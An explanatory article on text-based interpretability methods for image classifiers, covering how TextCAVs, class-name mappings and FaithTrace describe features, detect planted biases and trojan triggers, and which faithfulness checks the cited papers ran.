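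For a normal ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, all the top words fit their classes. For "bucket" they include "diaper pail" and "laundry basket", and for "cellphone" they include "mp3 player" and "cordless phone". The maps evidently work, but the words are close to what a thesaurus could list and don't show which features of a bucket the classifier uses.

### Two X-ray classifiers and four secret triggers

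A test with chest X-rays is more informative because Nicolson and colleagues changed the classifier. They trained one network on the usual data and another on data in which every patient with atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) also had a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They created the second dataset by removing patients who had atelectasis but no device. They then used a CLIP model trained on medical images to rank 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports for each network, and labelled the top 50 for atelectasis.

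| Top 50 sentences for atelectasis | Usual data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| About support devices | 13 | 44 |

For the other four classes, the share of relevant sentences changed by at most ten percentage points. So the description changed mainly for the class with the planted bias, and it included the right cause. The comparison covered only one pair of networks, and the researchers judged the sentences themselves.

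The 13 device sentences for the ordinary network are harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network may really use devices, the maps may be inaccurate, or the gradient may be noisy, but they do not determine which explanation applies.

In the SaTML competition, TextCAVs identified all four secret triggers, including the carrot that FEUD had missed. The top words for "drum" in a trojaned network would normally be drums and similar objects. Casper and colleagues describe an automatic solution that also measures each word on a clean ImageNet network and ranks the words by the difference:

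$$D_{t,k} = S_{t,k}^{\text{trojaned}} - S_{t,k}^{\text{clean}}$$

Subtraction removes ordinary associations, including any that the maps add for both networks. CLIP alone seems unlikely to have supplied "carrot" for "drum", so this is strong evidence that the method found something in the classifier. But the rules allowed any means of guessing, so the result doesn't show how well the automatic ranking works without human judgement.

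Needing a clean network limits the method in practice. In the competition, the clean network probably differed from the trojaned one in little besides the trojan. Someone checking a downloaded classifier may have to use a clean network that another group trained separately, and then many harmless differences will also appear in the ranking. Without a clean network, an expert can remove the expected words by hand and test new guesses.

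### Learning from class names

Methods that map a classifier's features into CLIP's space are trained to match CLIP's embeddings. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) argue in *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models* that this biases them towards interpreting CLIP instead of the classifier. Their alternative uses only the class names to relate the classifier to a text encoder that has never been trained on images.

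*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) describes an earlier version of this method, which starts from the classifier's final layer. Each class has a name and a list of weights in that layer, so ImageNet provides 1,000 pairs. A small network learns to turn text such as "an image of a tench" into the weights for "tench" (a fish). Training takes about ten seconds. The network can then map any other phrase into the classifier's feature space for comparison with an image's features.

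To test this, the researchers trained on 900 classes and held out 100. With a ResNet-50, the predicted weights identified 33.3% of pictures from the held-out classes when the program could choose among all 1,000 classes, compared with 0.2% for a map with random parameters. So the map works for some unfamiliar names, but these were mostly names of objects similar to the training classes. Accuracy was 14.4% with names of textures and 10.8% with names of scenes, which is above chance but well below CLIP's 41.7% and 37.4%. This matters because textures and backgrounds are often what a class description most needs to get right.

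The method can also produce sentences. The language model GPT-2 generates 20 candidates, steered towards the picture's features, and the program keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the picture. When a ResNet-50 mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano, the sentence mentioned lava and a red glow. The researchers infer that the classifier is sensitive to changes in colour. That may be right, but text close to "volcano" would probably mention lava even if the classifier weren't sensitive to colour.

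The sentences scored 30.6 on CLIP similarity, compared with about 28.5 for systems trained on written explanations. The method had an advantage because it had used CLIP similarity to choose its sentences. Sammani and Deligiannis also generated pictures from the sentences and compared the classifier's features for the new and original pictures. Their method scored 0.708 on this measure, and the others between 0.703 and 0.710.

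The later method maps the picture's features into the text encoder's space. It needs no labels, since it uses the classifier's own probabilities as the target. If $o_i$ is the classifier's probability for class $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability computed from the similarity between the mapped features and the class name, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{1000} o_i \log q_i$$

This preserves the classifier's predictions well. Across 40 classifiers, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.2 percentage points. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.8%.

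However, the loss constrains only the similarities to the class names. The mapped features consist of 384 numbers, and 1,000 similarities are more than enough to determine them. If the match were perfect, two classifiers that gave a picture the same probabilities would therefore get the same text, even if they relied on different parts of the picture. For a husky in the snow, the fur classifier and the snow classifier might both give "husky" nearly all the probability. The similarity of the mapped features to "snow" would then depend on how the text encoder relates "snow" to "husky". The smaller probabilities might still distinguish the two classifiers, for example if the snow classifier gave a little probability to "snowmobile".

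One of the paper's examples shows the text encoder adding content. For a picture of a drake, a male duck, the closest words included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates "drake" with the musician. Sammani and colleagues report that such words contributed only about 0.01% of the class score and that a word list made for ImageNet reduces the problem. Mistakes like this are easy to notice, but a reader would probably have believed the description if the encoder had added "pond" instead.

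### Where the words come from

A translator can add content in the same way. Taghanaki and colleagues take the words "grass" and "Frisbee" for one set of dog pictures as a sign that it contains many dogs playing outdoors. But the last stage of the translator's training used captions from COCO, which labels only 80 kinds of object, including frisbees. The translator may therefore mention frisbees whenever the features indicate a dog on grass. The paper recommends further checks that the language model's biases don't contribute.

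Features can also encode things that hardly affect the prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, give the example of a cat picture that an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, described as "cushions". Text-To-Concept maps all the features into CLIP's space and picks the closest phrase. Yamauchi and colleagues instead found the six features that contributed most to the prediction and used activation maximisation to make a picture showing them. The closest phrase was then "whisker spots".

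FaithTrace, a 2026 method, ranks phrases by a directional derivative, much as TextCAVs does, but does so for a single picture. Yamauchi and colleagues used the same measure to check Text-To-Concept on a ResNet-50. For 39% of the pictures, moving the features towards Text-To-Concept's top phrase lowered the predicted class's score. On four of five classifiers, larger steps towards its phrases raised the classifier's confidence less than steps towards randomly chosen candidates did.

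FaithTrace's own phrases lowered the score for only 3.6% of the pictures, which is unsurprising because it chooses phrases by that measure. The choice and the measurement also rely on the same map to CLIP, so this test can't detect errors in the map, such as confusing snow with fur. A more independent check used activation maximisation to make a picture whose features matched the shifted ones. For the phrase "perched on rock", the picture showed rock-like textures, which suggests that the direction represents something similar in the classifier. The paper shows only a few such examples.

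A naming method can also be tested on directions whose meaning is already known. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) set up ten directions in a classifier, one for each class. They used CLIP to choose each direction's name from 20,000 words, based on the pictures that matched the direction best. Nine of the names fit, but the "frog" direction was named "mating", with "frog" ranked fifth.

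Research on language models has the same problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines systems that use one language model to describe another's internal activity. The describing model may answer from the input text or its own knowledge instead of from that activity. To separate these sources, the researchers taught the model being described facts that the describing model didn't know. The carrot trigger and the altered X-ray data are similar tests for image classifiers, because a translator can't guess a planted association from general knowledge.

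### Which checks the papers ran

| Check | Warning sign | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Use random features or those of another picture | The text still fits the original picture | Sammani and colleagues, for class names only |
| Hold out some names while training the map | The map misplaces them | Sammani and Deligiannis, with 100 classes |
| Compare the chosen phrases with random ones | The random ones do as well | Yamauchi and colleagues, in 2025 and 2026 |
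| Plant an association in the classifier | The text doesn't mention it | Nicolson and colleagues, with X-rays |
| Repeat everything with an untrained classifier | The text hardly changes | None of these papers, in its main experiments |

In the check, the accuracy of one ResNet-101 fell from 81.5% to 0.1% with random features and to 1.7% with features from another picture. The class names therefore depend on the features, but the check doesn't show whether words such as "snow" depend on them too.

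The same check would be useful for TExplain. Feeding the translator the average features of many pictures would show which words it produces when it has no information about any particular picture. A researcher could then discount those words in the class descriptions.

To test an untrained classifier, one would give the network random weights and train a new translator on its features. Such a network still preserves much of the information in the picture, so a translator trained on millions of captions might learn to describe the picture quite well. If "water" were still the top word for "fish", that word couldn't count as evidence of what the trained classifier had learned.
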